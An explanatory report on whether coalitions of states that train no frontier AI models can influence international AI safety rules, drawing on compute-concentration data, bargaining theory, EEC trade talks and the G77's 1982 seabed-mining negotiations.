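# Can coalitions of states without frontier compute shape the rules for advanced AI?

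## Who lacks frontier compute, and what would count as shaping the rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Firms in the United States and China train nearly all of them, so most governments have no frontier developer on their own territory to regulate. The models' effects still cross borders. For example, a criminal in one country can use a model trained in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Since 2023 governments have discussed common rules for these systems at international summits, at the United Nations and in bilateral talks. The question here is whether states that train no frontier models can affect those rules by acting together.

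### Why the best models need so much computing power

The two sets of states differ chiefly in computing power, or compute. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts gradually during training as it processes huge quantities of text, images and code. Developers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as they increase the training data, the size of the model and the amount of arithmetic used to train it, a pattern known as scaling laws. They count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly single additions or multiplications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI inputs, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has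 grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it could estimate, for Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Developers now seldom publish these numbers, so larger runs have probably gone uncounted.

A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations needs a building of its own. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit of compute, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one H100 would need about 16,000 years to finish the run. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice because the chips spend part of their time exchanging results and waiting for one another. To reduce these delays, developers pack the chips close together and link them with very fast connections. Frontier compute means clusters on this scale.

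Belfield acknowledges that the concentration of chips would matter much less for governance than it does today if scaling stopped producing worthwhile gains, or if developers learned to train well across many small sites. States without frontier compute can still use AI. As the London think tank Chatham House points out, their governments can take open-weight models, which anyone may download, and adapt them to local languages and needs. But these states cannot train the next frontier model or order a domestic firm to hold one back.

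### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI measures who holds AI compute in two ways, and the results differ. The first tracks chips across borders. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show fairly well where they go next. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of chips by number, about 18%, but they are less powerful, partly because US export controls block its access to the best ones.

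The second count is by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is about half the customs figure, and one likely reason is that the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute.

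The owners of AI compute are often not its users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and much of the world's stock runs advertising, search and other services rather than training frontier models. Training compute is even more concentrated. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. Other countries received close to a fifth of recent AI compute but train almost no frontier models with it.

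The largest single site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next four largest sites are also American. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026, when it was about a quarter smaller, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects $58 billion for early 2027. That is consistent with *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), which estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and reckons that four in five are within a factor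 of 1.4 of the true value.

China is a long way behind on this measure. According to the November revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, between 5% and 6% of Colossus 2's capacity. Still, few governments could afford the $6.4 billion that Horinger cost. By August, Colossus 2 had cost roughly five times Barbados's annual GDP.

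Catching up is harder than the price suggests because the largest sites keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a state that began a copy of Colossus 2 today and finished it in two years would own a site with about a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest.

### Three groups of states without it

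The United States and China are the producers, the states whose firms make frontier AI. All other states, nearly two hundred of them, are non-producers, which are affected by frontier AI but make little or none of it. They have so little in common that it helps to split them into three groups.

A few of these states supply equipment, components or services that the producers cannot easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that sits beside those chips, and Japanese firms supply materials and equipment. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each controlled item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

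The next group is rich states and blocs with large markets and few frontier firms, and the European Union is the main example. It holds less than 5% of frontier compute, according to figures in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, and Chatham House expects that it will not become a frontier leader. Germany and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI clusters. Britain is also in this group, as Google bought DeepMind, a leading British laboratory, in 2014.

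Most states have neither a vital supplier nor a market that a frontier developer would greatly miss. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. The United States and China appear in most or all layers. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear in only one or two, and other countries have no profile in the report.

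Three of the four example states are fairly easy to place. The Netherlands is a supplier, but as an EU member it also belongs partly to the second group. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has neither chips nor a sizable market. Kenya has a much larger economy and matters in its region, but it too falls in the majority. Neither Kenya nor Barbados is among the 47 countries and territories that Liu and Turobov profile.

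India's population makes it one of the largest potential markets for any AI company, like the EU, but its income per head and long membership of the developing countries' coalitions put it with Kenya. Its government can plausibly speak for either side, and including India changes the nature of a coalition.

The Gulf states are also hard to classify, because a state can have a great deal of compute on its soil and still depend on a foreign government for the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. The United Arab Emirates was the first international partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant data centres. In Chatham House's reading, the Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American systems. Liu and Turobov argue more generally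 that neither the location of a plant nor the nationality of its owner establishes government control. By their count, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four.

Japan is both a supplier and a rich market. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere aim for the frontier but operate well short of American scale. Taiwan may be the oddest case. It makes the chips everyone depends on but has no seat at the United Nations, so it could not join a coalition there.

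### What the rules would consist of

The rules in question belong to a safety regime, the set of rules, tests, reports and checks that states would use to try to keep frontier AI from causing serious harm. Proposals differ a good deal, but most draw on the same five parts.

- Pre-deployment testing: developers or independent evaluators examine a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before the public can use it.
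- Incident reporting: developers tell an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Capability thresholds: regulators name in advance the abilities that bring stricter duties once a model shows them.
- Verification: inspectors or technical devices check that developers and states are doing what they promised.
- Limits on training: governments require permission for training runs above a certain size or risk, or forbid them outright.

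Capability thresholds are hard to apply because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Some governments have therefore used training compute as a stand-in. Notably, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under one verification proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

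Belfield would enforce the regime by denying advanced chips to companies or countries outside it. His plan needs the cooperation of perhaps five to ten companies and the few governments that control the chip supply. In principle, it could run without consulting countries such as Kenya or Barbados.

### Three grades of influence

A coalition influences the agenda when it changes what states discuss. Suppose thirty small island states persuade the host of an AI summit to hold a session on AI-assisted fraud against small banks, which the producers had not planned to discuss. They have influenced the agenda, even if nothing comes of the session.

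A coalition influences the text when it changes what states agree to. Suppose the summit leads to a treaty, and the islands get a clause into it that requires a developer to warn, within seven days, any country whose residents its model has helped defraud. The clause counts as influence if the producers would not have written it themselves.

A coalition influences conduct when it changes what producers do. For example, a year after the clause is adopted, a Californian developer might discover that criminals have used its model to empty accounts in Barbados. The clause would have influenced its conduct if the developer warned the Barbadian government within the week and would otherwise have kept quiet.

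The last condition is the difficult one, because if the developer already warned every affected government as a matter of policy, the clause the islands obtained changed nothing. One grade also does not necessarily lead to the next. Producers can stay out of a treaty whose text the coalition largely wrote, and they can change their conduct without a treaty, for example to keep access to a market. Shaping the rules has to mean at least the second grade, but anyone who cares about the rules because they might prevent harm will want the third.

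### Two older cases

AI diplomacy is too young to offer much evidence about conduct, so it helps to look at negotiations whose results have had decades to show. Two stand out because a few states had the technology and many had little besides their numbers. In the talks on deep seabed mining that produced the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, firms from a handful of industrial countries were developing the means to lift minerals from the ocean floor. The Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, had a large majority of the delegations but hardly any mining technology. In the World Trade Organization's talks on patents and medicines, which led to a declaration in 2001, companies in a few rich countries held the patents on the main HIV drugs, while the Africa Group, the organisation's African members negotiating together, had most of the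 world's HIV patients.

Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1982, so the G77 was bargaining over a future industry. The medicines, by contrast, were already on sale, and a competent factory in another country could copy them. Frontier models are also on sale, but no developer outside the producer states can yet build an equivalent.

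## Where can bargaining power come from without the technology?

The G77 and the Africa Group had something to bargain with although neither owned the technology. Theories of negotiation start with each side's outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. A tenant with offers on two other flats can ask for a lower rent, while an equally rich tenant whose lease ends tomorrow probably cannot.

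Habeeb argues in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* that military strength affects negotiations between states through how many alternatives each side has, how committed each is to a settlement and how far each can control the outcome alone. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that when two countries depend on each other, the one that would lose less from ending the relationship has the advantage. They distinguished a country's immediate loss from the loss that remains after it has found other suppliers or changed its policies, and thought the lasting loss mattered more for power.

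### A worked example

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement. He listed properties that a reasonable division should have, such as wasting nothing and treating identical parties alike, and proved that only one rule has them all. That rule chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would get without an agreement. If the sides can transfer value one for one, the product is largest when their gains are equal, so each side gets its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds. Miklánek's *Game Theory* calls this the split-the-difference rule.

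Suppose the producers of a technology and a coalition of non-producers are negotiating rules worth a combined 100 to them. Without a deal, the producers would get 60, because they could go on selling the technology, and the coalition would get 5. Agreement adds 35, and each side takes half, or 17.5, so the coalition ends with 22.5 and the producers with 77.5.

Suppose that banks refuse to lend to the producers until the rules are settled, and the producers' outside option falls to 30. Agreement then adds 65, and the coalition gets 37.5, even though it is no richer and no better able to manage without a deal. In this example, the coalition's share is always 50 plus half the difference between its own outside option and the producers', so lowering the producers' option by a point helps the coalition as much as raising its own by a point.

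The producers can respond by making separate deals with some of the coalition's members. If these deals raise the producers' outside option from 30 to 50, the coalition's total drops from 37.5 to 27.5. Suppose the coalition has thirty members, who would have shared the 37.5 equally at 1.25 each. The producers gain 10 from the higher outside option, so they can give six members 1.5 each to defect and still come out 1 ahead. Those six do better than they would have by staying in the coalition, and the other twenty-four do worse.

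Sometimes no deal is possible. If a deal would be worth 100 in total, but the producers could get 60 alone and the coalition 45, no division would satisfy both, because together they would need at least 105.

### Fifty years of trade talks with Europe

In *When Do ‘Weak’ States Win?*, Jones (2014) compared ten trade negotiations since the 1960s between European countries and their former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. In four of them, she found a large gap between what the Europeans had wanted and the outcome.

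In 1963, eighteen French-speaking African states accepted an offer from the European Economic Community (EEC) that met none of their main demands. These states sent an estimated 72% of their exports to the EEC and got nearly all their aid from it. Three years later, Nigeria got most of what it asked for from the EEC. Nigeria's trade depended on Britain, which had not yet joined the EEC, so it could leave the talks no worse off.

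By the time of the Lomé Convention in 1975, Britain had joined the European Community, and nearly all of the forty-six states in the talks had a lot to lose from failure. The Europeans now did too, because oil prices had jumped in 1973, sugar prices had risen eightfold in about two years, and European governments were worried about their supplies of raw materials. In terms of the example, both outside options had fallen. The forty-six won wide access to the European market without having to open their own. The next five negotiations favored Europe, as debt crises made the smaller states more dependent and the end of the Cold War made them less useful. Under the agreement of 2000, European aid per person, adjusted for inflation, was less than half its 1975 level.

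Negotiating skill mattered too. Nigeria let the EEC keep its principle that both sides must make concessions, but offered only symbolic ones. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania refused even those, and their talks stalled. When the three returned to negotiations in 1967, Nigeria had already signed and no European government was still pressing their case. They got slightly worse terms.

Jones assesses the texts that governments agreed to, so most of her evidence concerns the second grade of influence, not conduct. Her measure of how much Europe valued an agreement is also imprecise. She describes the French-speaking states' strategic value in 1963 as high in one passage and low in another. The figures on trade and aid are more reliable.

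### What the example leaves out

Nash's model assumes that both parties know exactly what each would get without a deal, but real delegations do not. Odell points out in *Negotiating Trade* that a government can work out the worst terms it should accept only by forecasting how other governments, markets and its own citizens would react if talks failed. A veteran trade negotiator told him that "most delegations don't know their own bottom lines". A coalition can therefore gain by changing what producers expect to happen if talks fail, even if the actual consequences for them would be the same.

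Coalitions can also draw bargaining power from domestic politics in the states they negotiate with. A minister can sign only what parliament, industry and voters will tolerate, and some of those groups may want what the coalition wants. During the Lomé talks, the British sugar company Tate & Lyle lobbied for imports from Commonwealth producers and even encouraged its workers to strike briefly to put pressure on British negotiators.

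The example also begins after somebody has decided who takes part, what they will discuss and what counts as a decision. Stephen Krasner's *Structural Conflict* (1985), a study of the developing countries' campaigns of the 1970s, is largely about that earlier stage. According to Du Plessis's *The Changing Position of the State and State Power in Global Affairs* (1998), Krasner distinguished relational power, the ability to do well under existing rules, from meta-power, the ability to change the rules. He thought developing countries tried to change the rules because they felt exposed in a world economy run by markets. He believed their success depended on international bodies that treated states as equals, the relative decline of the United States, and a shared account of why the world economy was unfair.

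### Votes, vetoes and consensus

Most United Nations bodies give each state one vote, so a coalition with a majority can put a subject on the agenda and pass a resolution that producers dislike. But General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, so producers that lose the vote can decline to join. Votes therefore give a coalition influence over the agenda and often the text, but much less over what producers do.

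A veto lets a minority stop a decision, and its value depends on how much the others want that decision. It therefore suits states resisting new obligations. States that want limits on producers would instead have to block something the producers want.

Jones found the same asymmetry in the free trade agreements that the European Union sought with African and Pacific states from 2002. These states kept most of the subjects they disliked out of the talks. Even under pressure, only 21 of about 60 states initialled agreements, and those covered only trade in goods. But the states won fewer new concessions than their predecessors had in 1975, even though they now depended less on Europe.

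Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a decision only if no member present formally objects. In principle, this gives Barbados the same veto as the United States. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), published by a law firm, notes that WTO members differ in their ability to sustain a veto, since a small state that blocks a deal may face pressure over aid or trade. *New Faces in the Green Room* (Patel, 2007) adds that members traditionally built consensus in small meetings dominated by the largest traders. By the time a proposal reached the full membership, a small delegation could either accept it or take the blame for its collapse.

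Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy". It argues that members launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, which tends to give fairly balanced results, but closed them through bargaining based on power. The clearest case is the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade agreement and joined the new organisation, whose members had to accept nearly all its agreements together, including one on patents. A country that refused would have lost its existing treaty rights in the two largest markets. It kept its veto, but the alternative to agreeing had become much worse.

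### Linked issues and scarce inputs

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. *Weak Powers and Globalism* lists it among the tactics that developing countries can now use well. But joining two subjects does not help by itself. In Nash's example, if the parties could settle both subjects without linking them, each side gets the same total from a joint negotiation as from two separate ones.

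Linkage helps when one side can offer something it values little and the other values a lot. Suppose the coalition in the first example can offer port access, which it values at 4 and the producers value at 24. The total to divide rises from 100 to 120, and the coalition's share rises from 22.5 to 32.5. Linkage can also make a coalition's threat believable when the coalition controls approval of something the producers need soon. Strong states can link issues too, and they usually have more to link. Jones reports that the EU took advantage of the other side's dependence on aid during the talks that led to the agreement of 2000.

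Control of an input gives leverage if producers cannot easily replace it and the holder can withhold it without serious harm to itself. In 1975 different African, Caribbean and Pacific states held the oil, uranium and sugar that Europe wanted, and by negotiating together they could use all of these at once. They lost this leverage as they grew poorer and more dependent. Leverage from any input also fades if buyers have time to find another source. ASML's chipmaking machines give stronger leverage than sugar because a rival would need many years to copy them.

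### Framing and the choice of forum

A coalition can also change what people think a negotiation is about. Officials may treat a patent dispute as a trade matter, about whether a country is keeping its promises to foreign companies. If newspapers treat it as a health matter, about whether patients will get their drugs, a government that defends the patent has to answer to its own voters. Odell and Sell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, use the 2001 medicines talks to explain how a coalition "lacking obvious power" won significant gains.

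Framing works best when producers already accept the principle behind it. In the 1970s Europe found it harder to demand equal concessions from poor countries because most governments had come to agree that rich countries should not ask for them.

The same proposal may also do better in one organisation than in another. Developing countries created the UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964 partly because they had little influence in the existing trade talks. Technology producers change forums too. In the early 1980s developing countries sought looser patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The United States and its allies moved the subject to the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where they could tie it to market access, and won stricter rules. Since either side can move, a friendly forum is most useful when it controls something the other side needs,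 such as a legal title.

### The sceptical view

Many people who have watched such talks think all this makes little difference. Tufts Magazine reports that the head of one of India's largest universities dismissed the idea of teaching negotiation to Third World officials, saying that a weak state negotiating with a strong one was like a lamb talking to a lion, and "the lamb always gets eaten". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom Jones quotes, argues that great powers cajole and coerce other states into accepting their rules, and that dependent states give in because they care more about keeping the trade than about its terms.

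As Keohane (2010) notes in *Stephen Krasner*, Krasner held that powerful states can, in the long run, destroy arrangements that work against their interests. But he also accepted that established arrangements last for a while, because states have invested in them and have no ready alternative. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how easily producers can leave an arrangement or build another. If they can always do so easily, they will never lack a good alternative for long, and a coalition's gains will be small or temporary.

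The coalition in Nash's example gets only 22.5 out of 100, which does not refute the sceptics. To refute them, one has to show that producers gave up something they wanted to keep. Jones tries to do this by comparing outcomes with the Europeans' opening demands, but this may overstate the smaller states' influence, because negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop. Private instructions to delegations, or the sums that companies spent opposing a clause, are better evidence where records of them survive.

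### Five conditions for leverage

These theories suggest five conditions under which states without a technology can affect its rules. Each is a hypothesis, and evidence could count against it.

1. Producers have a poor outside option. Coalitions should do better when producers need an agreement and lose ground when that need fades. A large and lasting gain from producers who could have done just as well without a deal would count against this.
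2. The coalition holds something hard to replace, such as a mineral, a market or a legal permission. This is often why the producers' outside option is poor, but producers may also need a deal for other reasons, such as fear of one another. The condition would look doubtful if producers found a substitute and the coalition's terms stayed as good as before.
3. The coalition stays together. Here the contrary evidence would be a divided coalition that did as well as a united one, or gains that survived after important members had made separate deals. The later European talks already suggest that states need less unity to block a proposal than to win something new. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) argues that an organisation's legal structure affects how easily coalitions form, so a split may say as much about the forum as about the members.
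4. Refusing the coalition is costly to producers' reputations. If producers refused in full public view and paid no price, or conceded just as much in talks that nobody was following, reputation was probably not the cause.
5. The coalition can use its gains without the producers' further help. Nash's example assumes that both sides carry out the deal, and in practice producers may not. A promise of money or technology that producers kept for decades after they had lost interest in it would count against this condition. So would a right that a coalition could use alone but that changed nothing.

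The first four conditions mainly concern what producers will agree to, and the fifth concerns what happens afterwards.

The first condition is the easiest to misapply. If we conclude that producers had a poor outside option because they gave way, every concession will seem to confirm the condition. The evidence has to come from before the result, for example from what producers were spending, what their lawyers advised, or which other suppliers they had approached.

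## How did the Group of 77 win its terms on seabed mining by 1982?

The minerals at stake in the seabed talks were manganese nodules, potato-like lumps of metal ore that lie loose on the deep ocean floor, most thickly in the Pacific. Scientists on the British ship *Challenger* found them in the 1870s. In 1959 John Mero, an American mining engineer, suggested in a report that they would be economical to mine, which drew considerable interest from American mining companies. His 1965 book estimated how much metal the nodules held. They contain manganese and iron, and smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt. Mero estimated that a company could raise, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and sell the metals for $40 to $100.

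To mine the deep seabed, a ship has to keep its position over four or five kilometres of water while it pumps or drags up ore. In 1969 UN officials thought that an international mining agency might need about $100 million to start, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002). By the late 1970s four consortia had the money and engineers for this work. The American companies Kennecott, US Steel and Lockheed and the Canadian nickel producer INCO led them, with partners in Western Europe and Japan. A few governments, including those of France and the Soviet Union, also ran programmes.

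The consortia still lacked a secure right to a mining site. In 1965, a committee reporting to a White House conference pointed out that miners would need exclusive rights to large areas (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*). The nodules lay outside every country's territory, so no government could grant such rights by itself. A company might lawfully collect nodules, much as a trawler takes fish from the high seas, but it could not keep a rival off the site it had spent years exploring.

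### Malta's proposal and the first votes

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle no state could own the deep seabed or its minerals, and everyone would have to benefit from their use. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), the official record of the first half of his speech, Pardo feared that technically advanced states would occupy the ocean floor for mining and missiles. He also warned that unrestricted mining would hold down the prices of minerals that some countries depended on exporting.

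Pardo described mining as imminent. Three months later, U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, reported that most people in the industry thought the nodules' prospects were highly uncertain, and might remain so for another decade or two.

The idea was less new than the speech made it seem. The president of the 1958 conference on the law of the sea had called the sea the common heritage of mankind, and in 1966 President Johnson had said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". The United States would have found it awkward to reject the principle outright, and it did not. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty under which states would regard seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind and pass substantial royalties to poor countries.

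Governments disagreed about whether the principle barred mining before an international regime existed. In December 1969 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2574 D, which declared that states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until then. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 126 members supported it. Most industrial states opposed it, and the American delegate said it had no binding legal effect.

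A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 2749, the Declaration of Principles, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It called the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind, barred any state from claiming sovereignty there and provided for an international regime under a generally agreed treaty. It did not specify who would do the mining. The G77 argued that the Declaration ruled out mining until the treaty was in place, while the United States maintained that mining was still a lawful use of the high seas.

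### A mining company for mankind

In 1971, thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states, among them Chile, Jamaica, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela, submitted a working paper of 45 articles to the UN's Seabed Committee. It was the first detailed proposal from developing countries on who would mine the seabed. They proposed an international authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would explore the seabed and mine it alone or in joint ventures. Trinidad and Tobago, which presented the paper, argued that licensing companies to mine was inconsistent with common heritage, because if mankind owned the minerals, its agent should take part in extracting them.

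The sponsors had not worked out how the company would operate, and the article on its structure and functions contained only a note that these questions remained. The paper mattered because it changed what delegates were arguing about. The International Seabed Authority notes that two earlier studies by the UN Secretariat had discussed direct mining by an international body, but neither had proposed a separate company. After 1971 the Enterprise appeared in every serious draft.

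The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 and assigned seabed mining to its First Committee, chaired by Paul Engo of Cameroon. By 1975 there were so many formal proposals that the conference asked each committee chairman to write a single text for everyone to work from. Engo's text was revised in 1976, 1977, 1979 and 1980, followed by a draft convention in 1981. Four disputes continued through all of these versions.

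### Who may mine

The G77 wanted the International Seabed Authority, the body that would run the regime, to conduct all mining through the Enterprise and to decide when anyone else could take part. The industrial states wanted companies to do the mining and the Authority to issue licences with little discretion.

Engo's 1975 text satisfied neither side. In April 1976 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, offered a compromise called the parallel system. Each company applying for a contract would propose two mine sites. The Authority would choose one for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company would mine the other. Since the company could not know which site it would lose, it had good reason to offer two of equal value. The Enterprise would also get a site that a company had already paid to explore.

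A version of the offer went into the 1976 draft. Many G77 members disliked it, and some wanted private companies to have only a temporary role. In September 1976 Kissinger added that the United States would agree to a way of financing the Enterprise so it could start mining at about the same time as the companies. Around then, negotiators also first discussed a later conference to review the system.

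The 1982 Convention kept the parallel system. Its Annex IV required member states to fund the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. The G77 had given up the single operator, but Article 155 gave it a way to reopen the question. A review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind all members once three-quarters had ratified them.

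### Technology transfer

A reserved site is of little use to a company that cannot mine it, so after the 1976 draft came out, G77 members, especially the newly industrialised countries, pressed for much stronger provisions on technology. In 1971 the thirteen states had asked for training, expert help and processing plants in developing countries. The G77 now wanted to require miners to share their equipment and methods.

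The American plan of 1970 had offered poor countries money from mining. In September 1976, Kissinger went further and proposed technology transfer provisions that would neutralise the industrial states' advantage over time.

Annex III of the Convention made technology transfer an obligation. Every company that signed a contract had to agree to sell the Enterprise the technology it was using, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not buy the same or equally good technology on the open market. A developing country mining a reserved site could ask for the same. The commitment would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The Enterprise would have to pay, but a company could not refuse a fair offer in order to protect its lead over a competitor.

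### Production limits

Zaire, then the largest producer of cobalt, and copper exporters such as Chile, Peru and Zambia stood to lose if seabed mining lowered prices. In the Seabed Committee, some states had proposed that the Authority control production and markets to prevent harmful price swings. According to the published UN minutes of a 1974 First Committee meeting, one delegation supported long-term production planning to stabilise prices. Leigh Ratiner, for the United States, replied that governments should look for ways to help land-based producers in developing countries if seabed mining harmed them, but should also protect consumers from artificial price increases.

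In April 1976 Kissinger accepted a temporary limit on seabed production, together with help for the countries affected, provided that the market alone would govern production after a fixed period. Negotiators then took years to settle the details. In 1977 one delegate complained that the draft limit could never restrict production, because it allowed everything the consortia planned to produce, which he put at 12 million tons of nodules by 1985.

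Article 151 of the Convention based the limit on nickel, the metal that made nodules worth mining. The limit would apply for about 25 years, beginning five years before the first commercial production. Seabed miners could supply all the growth in world nickel demand from those first five years and 60% of the growth after that. If the world used 1 million tonnes a year at the outset and demand grew by 30,000 tonnes annually, the ceiling would be 150,000 tonnes when the first mine opened and 330,000 tonnes ten years later, when the world would be using 1.45 million. That would still leave 1.12 million tonnes of demand for land-based mines, more than the 1 million at the outset. The Convention also reserved the first 38,000 tonnes under the ceiling for the Enterprise.

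### Votes in the Council

Pardo had told the UN General Assembly in 1967 that states able to mine the seabed would hardly accept a body in which small countries had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union. The G77 nevertheless asked for one vote per state, while the industrial states wanted voting rules that gave them an effective veto. In 1976 Kissinger proposed an Assembly of all members and a smaller Council whose membership would reflect the interests of the states most concerned with seabed mining, as producers or consumers.

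The delegates settled on three levels of majority in 1980. The Convention kept one vote per state in the Assembly. The Council had 36 members: four large consumers or importers of the minerals, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, six developing countries with special interests, and eighteen that the Assembly would choose to balance the regions. One of the consumer seats was reserved for the largest consumer, which was then the United States.

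The Council's 36 members decided by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. If everyone voted, ten members could block a decision that needed three-quarters. The consumer and investor groups had only eight seats between them, and at least two of those went to Eastern Europe, so the Western mining states would need allies to block such a decision. They had more protection on the decisions that mattered most to miners. The Council could adopt the mining rules only by consensus. If the Authority's technical experts recommended a company's plan, the Council could reject it only if every member agreed, leaving aside the states behind the application.

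### Why the industrial states conceded so much

Satya Nandan led Fiji's delegation and chaired the G77 in 1978 and 1979, so the account he wrote with colleagues is close to the coalition's own view. But the two American positions are on public record. In 1970 the United States offered licences and royalties. By the end of 1976 it had accepted an international competitor to its own companies and offered to help pay for it and share technology with it.

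The G77 won its terms partly because of a package deal. In 1970 the General Assembly decided that one conference would cover the seabed, fishing, the width of the territorial sea and the passage of ships through straits. Passage through straits was a military question for the United States and the Soviet Union. Most states wanted to widen their territorial seas from three nautical miles to twelve, which would have put more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar and Hormuz, entirely inside coastal states' waters. Submarines normally have to surface when crossing a foreign territorial sea, so the two powers wanted a special right of passage. For that they needed the agreement of coastal states, many of them G77 members.

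Issue linkage of this kind suited the G77 because most of its members had no strait to guard and gave up little by supporting free passage. Kissinger made the connection explicit by offering the parallel system only as part of an overall settlement, which also had to protect marine research and provide for settling disputes. The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, reminded delegates on the last day that the convention and its resolutions "constituted an integral whole". States generally could not accept only the chapters they liked. The United Nations' *Statement by the delegation of Turkey dated 17 April 1982* (1982) shows that Turkey asked for a right to make reservations, meaning to join without accepting certain articles, and treated this as a minimum condition for taking part. The conference did not grant it. The package gave the G77 leverage as long as the maritime powers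 believed that only a treaty could secure their passage.

The conference's procedure also helped, because it gave both sides reason to keep negotiating. Delegates had agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every effort to reach consensus, after which a two-thirds majority would decide. The industrial states knew that they would probably lose a vote. The G77 had roughly 120 members and could usually have won one, but a mining treaty without the mining states would have produced neither revenue nor technology.

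The chairmen drafted the texts, and most of those working on the seabed came from developing countries. Engo ran the committee, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka its first working group, and Francis Njenga of Kenya the later group on who could mine. Engo said he had written the 1975 text in the light of two Assembly resolutions, the Declaration of Principles and the 1974 declaration on a New International Economic Order. Non-binding resolutions thus became the starting point for a treaty, and the G77's influence over the agenda gave it influence over the text.

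Finally, the consortia expected to mine. They were spending money on exploration and had published production plans, and in 1978 one of them raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific floor. A treaty could give them secure title, which no single government could. The Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reports that even in 1982 the American refusal to compromise over mining rights worried some mining companies. Their worry is better evidence than the concessions that the alternative to a treaty was poor, since these companies had money at stake.

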